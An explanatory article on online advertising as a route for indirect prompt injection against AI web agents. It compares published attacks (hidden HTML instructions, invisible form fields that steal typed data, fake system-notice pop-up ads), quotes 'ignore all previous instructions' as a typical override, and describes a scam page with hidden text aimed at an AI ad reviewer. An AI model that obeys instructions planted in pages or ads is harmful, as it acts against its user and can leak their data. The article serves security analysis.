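# Online advertising as a channel for attacking AI web agents

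## How web agents read pages and how online ads reach them

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for its user by observing web pages and clicking, typing and navigating. Many of the pages it visits carry ads, which almost anyone with an account and a budget can buy. An advertiser can therefore show an agent text and images without breaking into the site, tampering with the agent's software or knowing what the user asked for. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed this route as an attack and argued that it requires much less of an attacker than earlier research had assumed.

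The attack is practical only if several conditions hold. The ad platform has to accept the ad, and the ad has to appear on a page that an agent opens, in the part that the agent reads. The agent then has to click the ad, and the click has to cause more harm than a wasted visit.

### The agent's loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a lentil soup on a recipe site and email the ingredients to a friend. The program that runs the agent captures the page open in the browser. It sends the capture to an AI model, along with the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and a record of the steps so far. The model returns one action, such as a click on the search box. The program performs the click and captures the new page. This cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit on steps.

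An agent can repeat this loop many times in one task. Wang and colleagues ran agents on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of tasks on replica shopping, classifieds and forum sites. Without any malicious ad, the agents averaged between about 5 and 17 steps, depending on the model and the form in which it received the page. Many of these steps open a new page, and on the open web each new page has its own ads.

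### Agents in use in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer an agent that works inside the user's existing browser. OpenAI's own browser, Atlas, stopped working on 9 August 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. Its functions moved to a Google Chrome extension, which OpenAI upgraded on 15 October. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, reports that the assistant only reads open tabs in Chat mode but can control them in Work mode to send messages, fill out forms or download files. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* confirms that this includes sites where the user is already signed in.

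Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* describes a browser extension that reads pages, clicks, types and fills in forms using the user's logins. It can also run tasks on a daily or weekly schedule, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. Google built a similar agent, auto browse, into Chrome itself. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent can access every site its user can reach, including those where the user is signed in. With permission, it can also use Google's password manager to sign in to other sites.

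These logins make a misled agent dangerous. An agent that can only read public pages can do little harm, but one with access to the user's mailbox can send mail. Agent makers therefore require the user's approval for some actions. Anthropic's agent waits for approval before making purchases or doing anything irreversible. Google's is meant to ask before it sends a message, submits a form or changes the user's data.

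Neither list includes an ordinary click on a link, although Anthropic offers a safety check on each action and Google restricts its agent to sites relevant to the task. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent's browser use, *Codex Chrome extension*, describes the default that comes closest to covering an ad click, because Codex asks before it interacts with each new website and an advertiser's site will usually be new.

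Google tells users that monitoring these tasks is their most important protection, but it allows subscribers to its Ultra plan to run up to 200 a day.

### What the agent receives

A person sees the recipe site as a page, but the model receives whatever the program captured, which can take several forms. A small, harmless ad for walking boots in the page's sidebar shows how these forms differ.

The first form is HTML, the code from which the browser builds the page. A simplified version of the ad might look like this:

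```
<div>
  <span>Sponsored</span>
  <a href="https://adplatform.example/click?id=8841">
    <img src="boot.jpg" alt="Brown walking boot">
    <b>Winter boots, 20% off</b>
    <span>Shop now</span>
  </a>
</div>
```

HTML is complete but long, and most of it concerns layout. Many agents therefore read the accessibility tree, the structured text description that browsers make for screen readers. It keeps each element's role and name and drops the styling. The agent's program usually adds numbers so that the model can refer to an element:

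```
[41] text "Sponsored"
[42] link "Brown walking boot Winter boots, 20% off Shop now"
[43]   image "Brown walking boot"
```

To follow the ad, the model only has to answer with a click on element 42.

A third form is the screenshot, where the ad appears as a rectangle with a photograph, a headline and a button, and the model returns the coordinates of the point to click. With Set-of-Marks, the program draws a numbered box on the screenshot around each element that the agent can choose. The boot ad might be number 17, and the model returns that number to select it.

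Web agent products combine visual input with a page's text or underlying elements. The permissions that Anthropic's extension requests include one to read the text of web pages and another to click, type and take screenshots. *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, Google's account of how it tests auto browse, describes agents that perceive both the visual layout and the elements underneath it.

An accessibility tree and a screenshot each leave out part of an ad. The tree omits colour, size and position, which are most of what a person uses to recognise an ad at a glance. It includes the word "Sponsored" if the platform supplies it as text, but in a line that looks like every other line. A screenshot keeps the visual cues and any words the advertiser has drawn into the image. Those words appear in the tree only if someone has typed them into the image's text description, which the screenshot doesn't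 show.

Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using only text and placing their ad in the page as a real element, so that it appeared in every form of observation. In an earlier experiment with pop-ups, Zhang and colleagues added the malicious content to the agent's observation without changing the page. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent working from the accessibility tree could not have read that content.

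Images can also influence an agent's choices. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, reports a test from StakeBench, a June 2026 benchmark, in which researchers changed only a product's image. The agent then selected that product 76.67% of the time, up from 10%. The test used a product listing rather than an ad, but ad slots also accept images.

### One input for orders and for content

At each turn of the loop, the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request for soup and the recipe page with its boot ad as one input. Text input is a sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. A developer can put labels around the part that came from the web, but the labels are also tokens. For this reason, Google (2026) tells developers who connect websites to agents that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself.

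Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker writes content meant to make an AI system act against its user's wishes and places it where the system will read it. The attacker never communicates with the model directly, because the model reads the content while carrying out an ordinary request from the user.

The term "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved that problem by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equivalent safeguard because they receive both instructions and data as text. Rijo traces the term to the programmer Simon Willison, who proposed it in September 2022. Five months later, Kai Greshake and five co-authors showed that instructions planted in retrieved content could compromise applications the attacker had never accessed directly.

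In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed a partial remedy, which was to train the model to rank the developer's rules above the user's requests, and both above third-party text. As Rijo rightly notes, this teaches the model to prefer some instructions over others but does not wall them off from each other.

A web agent is an easy target for this kind of attack because it has to read pages written by strangers. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, counts any tool that fetches web pages as a route for injection. Parker's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) lists third-party content in embedded frames as one place where an injection can appear, and display ads commonly arrive in such frames. The browser keeps an embedded frame's scripts apart from those of the surrounding page, but an agent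 that reads both has no such separation. University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* uses an ad as its example of a frame that attacks the outer page.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and confirmed 12,075 prompt injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 120,000. Site operators had written four fifths of the injections, often to confuse or fend off AI crawlers, so most were not attacks on users.

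Instructions embedded in web pages rarely worked when Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing them, in 5,200 trials. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure, which suggests that models make some use of cues about where text came from.

These figures are not a reliable estimate for ads, because the models were summarising and had nothing to click. Nearly all the injections were also blunt attempts to override the task, many of them opening with some version of "ignore all previous instructions", which developers have had four years to train against. An ad does not have to tell the agent to abandon its task. Wang and colleagues instead tried to make clicking the ad look like a necessary step in that task.

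### One impression, from empty slot to landing page

The boot ad got onto the recipe site through a process that involves several companies. Before anyone visits the page, the site's publisher marks out an ad slot and adds a piece of the ad platform's code. The advertiser uploads a creative, meaning the text, images and link of the ad, and sets a budget and an intended audience. The platform then reviews the creative. The remaining steps happen during each visit and take a fraction of a second.

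1. The agent's browser asks for the recipe page. The publisher's server sends it, with the recipe in place and the ad slot still empty. The publisher controls this step and decides where the slot sits and how large it is.
2. The platform's code runs in the browser and sends an ad request. The request typically includes the address of the page, the size of the slot, the type of browser, a rough location and, where the law and the browser allow it, an identifier for the visitor. The platform decides what it collects.
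3. The platform holds an auction among the ads that qualify for this page and this visitor. It may also invite outside companies that bid for their own clients. Advertisers set their bids, or the rules by which software bids for them, and the platform sets the rules of the auction.
4. The platform picks the winner, by price and often also by its estimate of how likely a click is. Then it selects the creative. If an advertiser has supplied several headlines and images, the platform may combine them itself, and the advertiser does not know in advance which combination a given visitor will see.
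5. The browser loads the creative into the slot. One display of an ad on one loaded page is an impression.
6. If the agent clicks, the browser usually goes first to an address that records the click for billing, and from there to the landing page.
7. The landing page opens. The advertiser controls it, and can fill it with far more than would fit in the slot.

A publisher usually doesn't see an ad before it runs on its site. It can block particular advertisers or whole categories of advertising, and some platforms let it remove single ads afterwards. Some publishers also sell slots directly to advertisers they know. In an ordinary auction, though, the platform chooses the ad separately for each visit, so two visitors who open the same page at the same moment can receive different ads. A user who sends an agent to a site because they trust it is therefore also trusting people the site's owner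 has never dealt with.

Because of this sequence, the survey by Khodayari and colleagues would likely miss injections inside ads. Common Crawl generally stores pages as the server sends them at step 1, before any scripts run, but an injection inside an ad would arrive at step 5. The absence of such injections from the survey is therefore not evidence that nobody has tried one.

Wang and colleagues' experiment also begins late in the sequence. They wrote a simple ad server that put the malicious ad straight into the pages of the test browser, without a platform's review or an auction, so they measured only how agents respond once an ad is on the page. They also stopped at the click, reasoning that the remaining steps are easier for an attacker who controls everything on the landing page. That assumption is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

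### Ads in search results and ads that look like content

The boot ad is a display ad, which appears as a separate block in a slot the publisher has set aside. Two other kinds of ad reach agents somewhat differently.

A sponsored search result appears when someone types a query. Advertisers bid on words or topics, and the search engine, acting as both publisher and ad platform, places the winning ads among the ordinary results in nearly the same format. Online marketplaces sell sponsored product listings in the same way. An agent encounters these ads when its task already requires it to choose a link, so the ads don't have to draw it away from the task.

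The third kind, called native ads, imitates the site's own content. The advertiser supplies a headline and a picture, and the publisher's template gives them the typeface and layout of an article or a recipe, often under a heading such as "You may also like". A small label is sometimes the only visible difference from the site's own content. Native ads and display ads are harder to tell apart for an agent that reads the accessibility tree than for a person, because the tree omits the border and colours that set a display ad apart.

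Wang and colleagues modelled their ads on the display formats of Google AdSense, the service through which many smaller sites sell ad space. Their main results come from a pop-up version. They did not test sponsored search results or native ads, where an attacker would have less need to give the agent a reason to click a malicious link.

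## What an ad slot gives an attacker compared with access to a page's HTML

The claim that advertising makes attacks on web agents practical depends on five premises:

1. A stranger can place content on a trusted page by buying an ad.
2. A deceptive ad can pass the ad platform's review.
3. The ad appears on pages that agents open and enters what the agents read.
4. One message can move agents whose model and task the attacker does not know.
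5. Enough clicks end in harm to repay the cost of the ads.

The attack is impossible if premise 1 or 2 is false. The other three premises can hold to varying degrees. As fewer agents see the ad, click it and go on to do damage, the attacker pays more for each victim, until the attack is no longer worth running.

Ad platforms are in the business of selling space to strangers, so what needs testing in Premise 1 is how much the buyer gets for the money. Wang and colleagues criticised earlier attacks for relying on powers that few people have in practice. This criticism is fair to some of those attacks but leaves out important parts of others.

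### Three things an attacker may need

An attacker may need write access to the page, knowledge of the agent's model, or knowledge of the user's goal, and having one doesn't imply having the others. For example, a dishonest site owner can write anything on a page without knowing which agents visit it, and an engineer at an AI company may know a model in detail but have no way to show it a message.

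*EIA* (Liao, Mo et al., 2024) assumes an attacker who can change a page's HTML, styling and scripts. The attacker adds an invisible copy of a form field near the real one, with a label telling the agent to type there. On a delivery form, the agent types the recipient's name into the copy. One second after the typing stops, a script sends the name to the attacker and then removes the copy, so the agent carries on with the real form and the user notices nothing. The most effective version of the attack captured the targeted piece of personal data in up to 70% of the form-filling steps tested.

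According to Liao and colleagues, the attacker could be a dishonest developer at the site or someone who has planted malicious code in a software library that honest developers use. Wang and colleagues are therefore right that EIA requires control of the page. But EIA already did without the other two advantages. Its attacker uses fixed wording rather than the model's parameters, and needs to know which forms the site has but not the user's task or the agent's earlier steps.

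*AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2024), also known as AdvWeb, likewise assumes access to the page's code. The attack hides an instruction in parts of the HTML that the browser does not display, so the page looks unchanged to a person. In the paper's example, an agent told to buy Microsoft shares buys Nvidia shares instead. Across 440 tasks, the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time against an agent running on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images.

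This attack is black-box, meaning the attacker never sees the model's parameters, but it still requires many interactions with the agent. Xu and colleagues had a language model write many candidate instructions, tried them on the agent, and trained the language model on the successes and failures. They also relied on knowing roughly what the user wanted to do, because the hidden instruction goes at the element the agent is about to use and changes one detail of an action the agent already intends to take. An attacker could guess that much on a page with a single purpose, such as an order form for shares.

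In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) by default gave their attacker the user's request, the position of the pop-up and details of the agent's software. Wang and colleagues' criticism concerns this default, but Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew less. They also named buying an ad slot as one way to deliver such a pop-up, six months before AdInject.

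Agents clicked the pop-up far more often when the attacker knew the user's request. On VisualWebArena, when the pop-up's text summarised the request, agents clicked it in 62.1% of the steps in which it appeared. When a language model had to guess the request from the screen, the figure fell to 8.0%. The drop was smaller on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, where the rate for agents working from plain screenshots fell from 93.3% to 53.9%.

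Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the attacker has relatively little need to know the pop-up's position holds for agents that receive numbered elements, but not for those that work from plain screenshots. When the pop-up told the screenshot agents to "click here" instead of giving coordinates, clicks fell from 93.3% to 11.3% of steps. An advertiser doesn't know the coordinates, so these results are a reason for caution about premise 4.

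Wang and colleagues' account is least fair to *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024). The attacker in that paper is a seller or forum member who can change only a photo or a piece of text in their own listing or post. In one attack, the seller alters the photo too slightly for a person to notice, causing a captioner (a model that describes images for the agent's main model) to produce a false description. Calculating those alterations requires access to the captioner's parameters, which is the assumption that Wang and colleagues object to. But many agents use captioners that anyone can download, so this assumption is much weaker than assuming access to GPT-4o's parameters.

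Wu and colleagues also ran two attacks that use none of the target's parameters. In one, they tuned the photo on several public image-recognition models and then tried it on GPT-4o. It misled GPT-4o in 10% of tasks, or 19% when GPT-4o first wrote its own captions. In the other, they added text to the listing, as an ordinary seller could, and the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 40% of tasks, compared with 31% for the white-box captioner attack on the same model. Wang and colleagues do not mention the text attack.

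The 40% figure is still a generous estimate of what a seller could achieve. Wu and colleagues started each run on the page with the manipulated item, so every agent saw it. They also wrote each attack goal for a particular task.

A month before AdInject, *WASP* (Evtimov et al., 2025) argued that researchers should test attackers under realistic limits on their power. In its benchmark, the attacker is an ordinary user of Reddit or of GitLab, a site for sharing and managing code. The benchmark's original version has 168 tasks, 96 on GitLab and 72 on Reddit, according to *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026).

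The attacker in WASP writes fixed texts and needs no knowledge of the model, but the tasks help the attacker in another way. *ceLLMate* (2025) describes the two requests that users make on GitLab. In both, the user gives the agent the address of an issue, a page where people report and discuss a problem, and asks it to comment on the issue or upvote it. The attacker wrote that issue, so the user sends the agent straight to the malicious text. The attacker doesn't have to guess the user's goal or compete for the agent's attention.

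| Attack | What the attacker can write | Knowledge of the model | Knowledge of the user's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA, by Liao and colleagues | The page's HTML, styling and scripts | None | None, but the attacker fits the trap to the site's forms |
| AdvAgent, by Xu and colleagues | Hidden parts of the page's HTML | No parameters, but many trial runs against the agent | The attacker must anticipate the agent's next action |
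| Pop-ups, by Zhang and colleagues | A pop-up wherever the screen has room | Details of the agent's software by default, less in some tests | The user's request by default, a guess or nothing in some tests |
| Altered listings, by Wu and colleagues | One photo or text in the attacker's own listing or post | The captioner's parameters in one attack, none in two others | The researchers wrote each attack for a particular task |
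| User posts in WASP, by Evtimov and colleagues | A post, issue or comment from the attacker's own account | None | None, but on GitLab the user sends the agent to the attacker's issue |
| Ad slot in AdInject, by Wang and colleagues | Static text, images and a link inside a slot | None | None, beyond a guess based on the site |

An attack through an ad slot requires less access than EIA or AdvAgent, and less than the pop-up attack in its default form. Its advantage over user posts and altered listings is small, because attackers who use those also control only their own content and don't need the model's parameters.

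### AdInject's attacker

The attacker in AdInject has only an ad account. The ad may contain static text, images and a link, but no scripts and no text hidden from people. The attacker cannot inspect or contact the agents that will read the ad.

An ad without scripts cannot read the recipe page, add a field to a form or send away what the agent types, so the silent theft in EIA is impossible. The attack can continue only if the agent clicks the ad and leaves the page. That gives the browser, the agent's software and the user a chance to stop it, which they would not have if the theft took place on the original page.

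The ban on hidden text rules out AdvAgent's method, so anyone watching the screen could read the whole message. Wang and colleagues reasonably consider this unimportant when an agent works unsupervised, but the ad platform's reviewers can read the message too.

Agents can read an image's text description in the accessibility tree, but people normally don't see it. Wang and colleagues' test ads had a field for such a description. When Zhang and colleagues left the description empty instead of repeating the malicious message there, clicks on VisualWebArena fell from 62.1% to 42.9% of steps. A platform that bans hidden text but lets advertisers write these descriptions therefore still gives attackers some of the benefit of hidden text.

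The attacker also cannot put the message wherever it would work best, because the publisher decides where the slot is.

AdInject's threat model gives the attacker no contact with the agents, which rules out both AdvAgent's training by trial and error and the calculations behind Wu and colleagues' captioner attack. The attacker must write one ad that works on every agent that loads it. A real advertiser is less restricted and could probably do better. They can subscribe to a popular agent and test ads on a private page before paying for any impressions. Once the ad is running, they can use the platform's click counts to drop versions that nobody clicks.

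An advertiser can infer something about the user's goal from where an ad will appear. One who chooses a recipe site knows that many visitors want to cook something. In one version of their attack, Wang and colleagues had a model guess likely goals from a site's homepage. Advertisers can infer much more with sponsored search results, since an ad for the search term "cancel gym membership" reaches agents whose task is fairly clear.

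*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker more than an advertiser gets. The study used nine test websites and planted malicious content in four kinds of places, including ad slots. The attacker doesn't have the model's parameters, but the program that writes new attacks receives the user's goal and a report on how earlier attempts went. It can also choose whether the ad appears after the agent's first, second or third step.

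After the agent clicks, a second malicious message appears on the page that opens. The agents in these tests could not leave the website they started on, so this second page belongs to the same site as the ad. An advertiser fully controls a landing page on another site, but cannot write on this site's own settings or checkout page. The harm that Huang and colleagues measured on these sites therefore required the ability to write on the site's own pages, which buying an ad does not provide.

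### Cases close to the line

Some attacks involve ads or look like ads without fitting premise 1. For example, a criminal who breaks into the company that delivers the boot ad can replace ads that have already passed review, add scripts and reach every page the company serves. This is a serious threat, but as a break-in it has more in common with the contaminated software library in EIA than with buying an ad. It also lacks AdInject's main attraction, which is that almost anyone can do it.

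An ad that contains scripts comes closer to giving an attacker access to the page's HTML. Some platforms accept interactive ads with code, often only from approved advertisers, so AdInject's threat model covers only the simplest kind of ad. The code's powers depend on where it runs. Many ads load in a cross-origin iframe, an embedded frame from another web domain. Code in such a frame can change the ad and record what an agent types into the ad, but the browser stops it from adding an invisible field to the site's checkout form. If the publisher lets the ad's code run directly in the page, the advertiser has roughly the same powers as the attacker in EIA.

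A site's own pop-ups, such as invitations to subscribe to a newsletter, give an outsider nothing to exploit because the publisher writes them. But in their main experiment, Wang and colleagues showed their ad as a pop-up, with a message claiming that it blocked content the agent needed. That claim is more believable in a box on top of the page than in a sidebar, but on a real site an advertiser can use such a box only if the publisher allows it. When Wang and colleagues moved the ad to a banner or a sidebar, agents clicked it less often but still in most runs.

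A seller's product photo, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments, is nearly an ad because the seller supplies static text and images and the marketplace decides where they appear. The main difference is that a display ad can link to the advertiser's own landing page, while a listing links to another page on the marketplace, where the seller can fill in only certain parts. A seller who pays the marketplace to show the listing more often has bought an ad slot, called a sponsored listing, but doesn't gain a landing page.

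### Comments and reviews cost nothing

If a stranger can post a comment or review for free, why would an attacker pay for an ad?

Free content can mislead agents. In *Who Pays the Price?*, the study that introduced StakeBench, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) restricted attackers to reviews, ratings and product information from sellers. They reasoned that no real reviewer or seller can rewrite a page at will. They tested two agent systems, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a replica shopping site. The planted content achieved the attacker's aim in 41.67% to 68.59% of runs, depending on the combination of system and model.

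There is also little evidence that ads influence agents more than other content does. Huang and colleagues tested both on the same sites. Across all eight models, instructions in ordinary page content, such as posts and support messages, achieved the attacker's aim in 15.9% of runs, compared with 13.9% for instructions in ads, so any advantage of ads has to come from how they reach agents.

The main weakness of free posts is that the agent may not see them. *MUZZLE* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for places to plant instructions and adjusts them after each attempt. On a busy forum, its new posts were largely ineffective because other posts quickly buried them and the agent never saw them. Comments have a similar problem. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* calls a stranger's comment on someone else's post the weakest position an attacker can have. WASP avoids this problem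 on GitLab by sending the agent to the attacker's issue.

Each ad impression puts the attacker's content on a page that a visitor is loading at that moment, so the attacker does not have to wait for an agent to scroll down to the right comment. A larger budget buys more impressions, but most of the visitors will be people, and the attacker may have to pay for those impressions too. A review that the attacker posts on a popular product can stay up for months and reach every agent that reads it at no extra cost.

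Ads also give the attacker a wider choice of sites than comments and reviews, which work only where strangers can post. A weather site may have no comments and a newspaper may check them before publication, but both may sell ad slots. Many platforms let advertisers select topics or individual sites, although publishers can block advertisers.

Neither an ad slot nor access to a page's HTML usually lets an attacker reach the pages where an agent's mistake would do the most harm, such as a bank's account pages. But the attacker may not need those pages, because an agent that reads an ad on a recipe site may also be able to open its user's mailbox.

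An attacker who can post for free on a marketplace or forum has little reason to buy an ad, unless the post would be hard to find among thousands of others. Ads make more sense for reaching agents on sites where strangers cannot post, or on many sites at once.

A comment is often the faster way to attack a single site, because it usually appears immediately, while an ad has to wait for review. An ad can be faster for an attack across many sites. Placing comments on a hundred sites may take a hundred accounts and a hundred posts, some of which moderators will delete, but once a platform has approved an ad, it can show the ad on all those sites without further work from the attacker.

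An attacker can stay anonymous more easily by posting on a forum for free than by buying ads. A forum account often requires only an email address. An advertiser also needs a way to pay, and some platforms ask for proof of identity. The attacker may have to get around these requirements again each time the platform closes an account.

After an attack, the ad platform may be able to trace the advertiser through the account, the payment and a stored copy of the ad. The user and the site's owner will find it harder to investigate, because reloading the page will probably show a different ad. A malicious comment usually stays on the page until someone removes it, so anyone who suspects it can go back, read it and report it.

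## Getting a deceptive ad past the ad platform's review

Some deceptive ads pass review. In *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*, a post about its enforcement in 2025, Google acknowledges that threats sometimes get through and says it acts on users' reports to remove them. But those ads are mostly meant to deceive people, while Premise 2 requires a platform to approve an ad whose wording works on agents.

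Neither Wang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues submitted an ad to a real platform, so the two main experiments provide no evidence on whether a deceptive ad would pass review.

Wang and colleagues also make two statements about ad review that are hard to reconcile. They say in their introduction that malicious ads are policed relatively leniently because of the business interests that connect the companies involved. But they warn in their limitations that getting a malicious ad through a real platform "presents significant practical hurdles". The four papers they cite for leniency are weak evidence about review in 2026. One is a survey of recommender systems, and another, from 2016, is about mobile apps. Li and colleagues' study of malicious web advertising, *Knowing Your Enemy*, is from 2012, long before platforms could review ads with large language models. Only the fourth, on detecting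 malware in ads, is recent (2024).

The argument about business interests is still reasonable. A platform loses money whenever it turns away an honest advertiser, and Google lists an 80% cut in wrongful suspensions among its 2025 achievements. A company that tries to avoid both rejecting honest advertisers and approving bad ads will let some bad ads through.

### How Google reviews an ad

Google's review process is the most relevant because Wang and colleagues modelled their ad on Google's formats, but an attacker could choose a platform with weaker review.

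Suppose the seller of the winter boots opens an account with Google Ads, Google's service for selling ad space. Google may first ask for proof of the seller's identity. According to Google's *Circumventing systems*, this can include a government photo ID or business registration papers, and an advertiser who submits false ones loses the account. The trade publication PPC Land reports that Google also pauses accounts when it cannot verify an advertiser's information or when a business might cause physical or financial harm.

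In Australia in 2025, 98% of the ads people saw came from verified advertisers, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*. Verification makes an advertiser easier to trace and ban, but Google learns little from it about what the advertiser's next ad will say.

The review of the ad itself starts automatically when the seller submits it. According to Google's *About the ad review process*, the review covers the headline, description, keywords, images, video and landing page. The landing page must be finished before the review. Most reviews take no more than one business day, and some take seconds. By the end of 2025, Google was instantly reviewing most new Responsive Search Ads, which it assembles from headlines and descriptions that the advertiser supplies. It planned to extend instant review to more formats in 2026.

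Google says its Gemini models consider the age of the account, the advertiser's behaviour and patterns across campaigns, as well as the ad itself. The same ad may therefore be treated differently if it comes from a new account rather than one that is ten years old.

When the software cannot decide on an ad, for example because the decision depends on context, it passes the ad to a trained human reviewer. Google's *What happens if you violate our policies* states that the software is modelled on human reviewers' decisions, and that each new decision can become training data.

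An approved ad can still lose its approval. Any edit restarts the review, and Google also considers user complaints, consumer reviews and regulators' warnings. It acted on more than four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024.

If Google finds a violation, it usually first disapproves the ad, which then cannot run until the advertiser fixes it and it passes another review. Repeated violations of the same policy bring up to three strikes, with heavier penalties each time, and eventually suspension. Google normally gives at least seven days' warning before it suspends an account, but gives none for violations it calls egregious, meaning unlawful or seriously harmful. A suspension stops every ad in the account. It also extends to related accounts, such as those that share a payment method, and to any new accounts the advertiser opens.

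### AdInject's ad under Google's rules

AdInject's ad was made to look like an urgent notice and had a button that supposedly closed an ad. Google's *Misleading ad design* policy prohibits ads that users may not recognise as ads. Two of its examples closely match AdInject's ad: "Ads that resemble system or site warnings or error messages", and ads with features that don't work, "such as close buttons".

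The first example covers the ad as Wang and colleagues wrote it. The second would apply on a live site, where an ad's button opens the advertiser's landing page. In the experiment, the button worked as described because the test software removed the ad after a click and skipped the landing page.

AdInject's improved version added text based on guesses about users' goals but kept both the notice and the button, so it would break the same rules. Another rule restricts standalone buttons in image ads when their purpose is unclear or they are too prominent. Google's *Update to the Misrepresentation* (2024) announced that this rule would take effect in January 2025, four months before AdInject appeared.

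Like Google, the ad platform AppLovin has a policy, *Misleading or Deceptive Claims*, that bans ads that imitate system notifications or include close buttons that don't work.

A reviewer who applied these rules would therefore reject AdInject's ad, which makes the study less realistic than its short note on moderation suggests. Wang and colleagues kept scripts and hidden text out of their ad because platforms restrict content, but they used wording that a major platform explicitly forbids. For comparison, they tested an ordinary coffee ad that would probably have passed review, and the agents never clicked it. They did not look for wording that both follows a platform's rules and misleads agents, which a real attacker would need.

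Having the design rule does not guarantee its enforcement, and advertisers keep trying to break the misrepresentation policy it belongs to. Google blocked or removed more than 421.5 million ads under that policy in 2025.

Google warns advertisers before suspending an account for a misleading design, and they can edit the ad and have it reviewed again, typically within 24 to 48 hours. This leniency makes sense for a shop that made a misleading button by mistake. An attacker who keeps submitting variations of a rejected ad to avoid detection breaks the rule against circumventing Google's systems, which brings immediate suspension and a permanent ban. Google has difficulty telling the attacker from the shop because both start by submitting a new version of a rejected ad.

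The attacker controls the landing page, but Google reviews it along with the ad and may catch a page that openly instructs agents to hand over data. The attacker could show Google one page and visitors another, but Google treats this practice, known as cloaking, as an egregious violation. Cloaking still happens, though it adds work and risk to an attack whose supposed appeal is that anyone with a small budget can carry it out.

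### Deceptive ads that reach people

Criminals have long used ad platforms to spread malware, phishing and fraud, a practice called malvertising. According to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*, Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts, including 602 million ads and 4 million accounts linked to scams. That is about 150 scam-related ads for every account suspended over scams, although some of the ads may have come from accounts that Google left open.

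These figures show that many people try to run bad ads, but not how many succeed. To estimate that, one would need to know what share of bad ads Google catches. Call this share *r*. If Google caught 8.3 billion bad ads, the number it missed is

8.3 billion × (1 − *r*) / *r*

The published total is consistent with about 8 million bad ads getting through, if review caught 99.9% of them, or about 920 million, if it caught 90%.

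The headline claim of Google's report is that it blocked over 99% of policy-violating ads before they ran. This figure can't be used as a value for *r* because it leaves out the ads Google never caught. According to the report's text, Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads and stopped over 99% of those before anyone saw them. The remainder could be as many as 83 million ads that ran for some time. Google does not say how long they ran or how many people saw them.

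The totals also include many ads unrelated to fraud. Google blocked or removed more than 372 million ads over trademarks and 755 million for breaking its rules on personalised advertising. It may count the same ad under several policies.

Yearly changes in account suspensions are no better as a guide to how many advertisers are dishonest. According to PPC Land, Google suspended 12.7 million advertiser accounts in 2023, 39.2 million in 2024 and 24.9 million in 2025. The number of dishonest advertisers is unlikely to have tripled and then fallen by more than a third. Google attributes the latest drop to more precise enforcement, so the figures reflect its methods at least as much as the advertisers' behaviour.

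Collecting ads from live pages and examining them gives a better estimate of what gets through. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) does this for advertorials, ads written and laid out like articles, in news outlets. Its review of earlier research cites a smaller study of news and misinformation sites, in which most of the problematic ads were native ads. It also describes work that followed deceptive ads to fake surveys and then to scam pages. In a separate study of 800 adults, only 9% recognised native ads as advertising.

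Deceptive ads therefore run on real sites, including sites that readers trust. Google's rules forbid ads that people can't distinguish from the surrounding content, but many people fail to recognise even labelled native ads. This record supports premise 2 in general, but it doesn't show how likely any particular ad is to pass review. Native ads that imitate articles are also quite different from a box presented as a system notice.

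### A scam page with a message for the AI reviewer

Platforms that use AI models to review ads may be vulnerable to the same kind of attack as web agents, because the reviewing model must read text written by strangers, some of whom have a strong interest in its decision.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented reader comments. The page also contained hidden text addressed to an AI system that checks ads, intended to make it approve the page. Unit 42 first reported the page in December 2025 and believed it was the first known case of its kind.

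Unit 42's article describes a page designed to get past an AI ad review, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had succeeded against an ad checker in actual use. Its account of the page names no ad platform and reports no decision to approve it. Even so, one heading calls the case the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, and the summary calls it "evasion", which could suggest that the trick worked.

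An attack of this kind would also have to get past checks that do not rely on the model reading the page. A platform can separately check the account's age, its payment history and the advertiser's record of earlier violations, none of which text on the page can change. Hidden instructions are also incriminating, since an honest seller of glasses has no reason to include them. Google's policy against circumventing its systems covers any attempt to interfere with the review, although its non-exhaustive list of examples does not mention messages to AI reviewers.

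The glasses page was meant to get past an AI reviewer and scam human shoppers. There is no sign that it was also meant to mislead shoppers' web agents. It is relevant to premise 2 because the scammer had already thought about how AI systems read text, and could use that knowledge to write for web agents as well.

### An ad that deceives only agents

Google's ad review software learns from the decisions of human reviewers, who judge whether an ad would deceive a person. An ad written to deceive AI agents might not deceive people, so it is unclear whether a reviewer would notice it.

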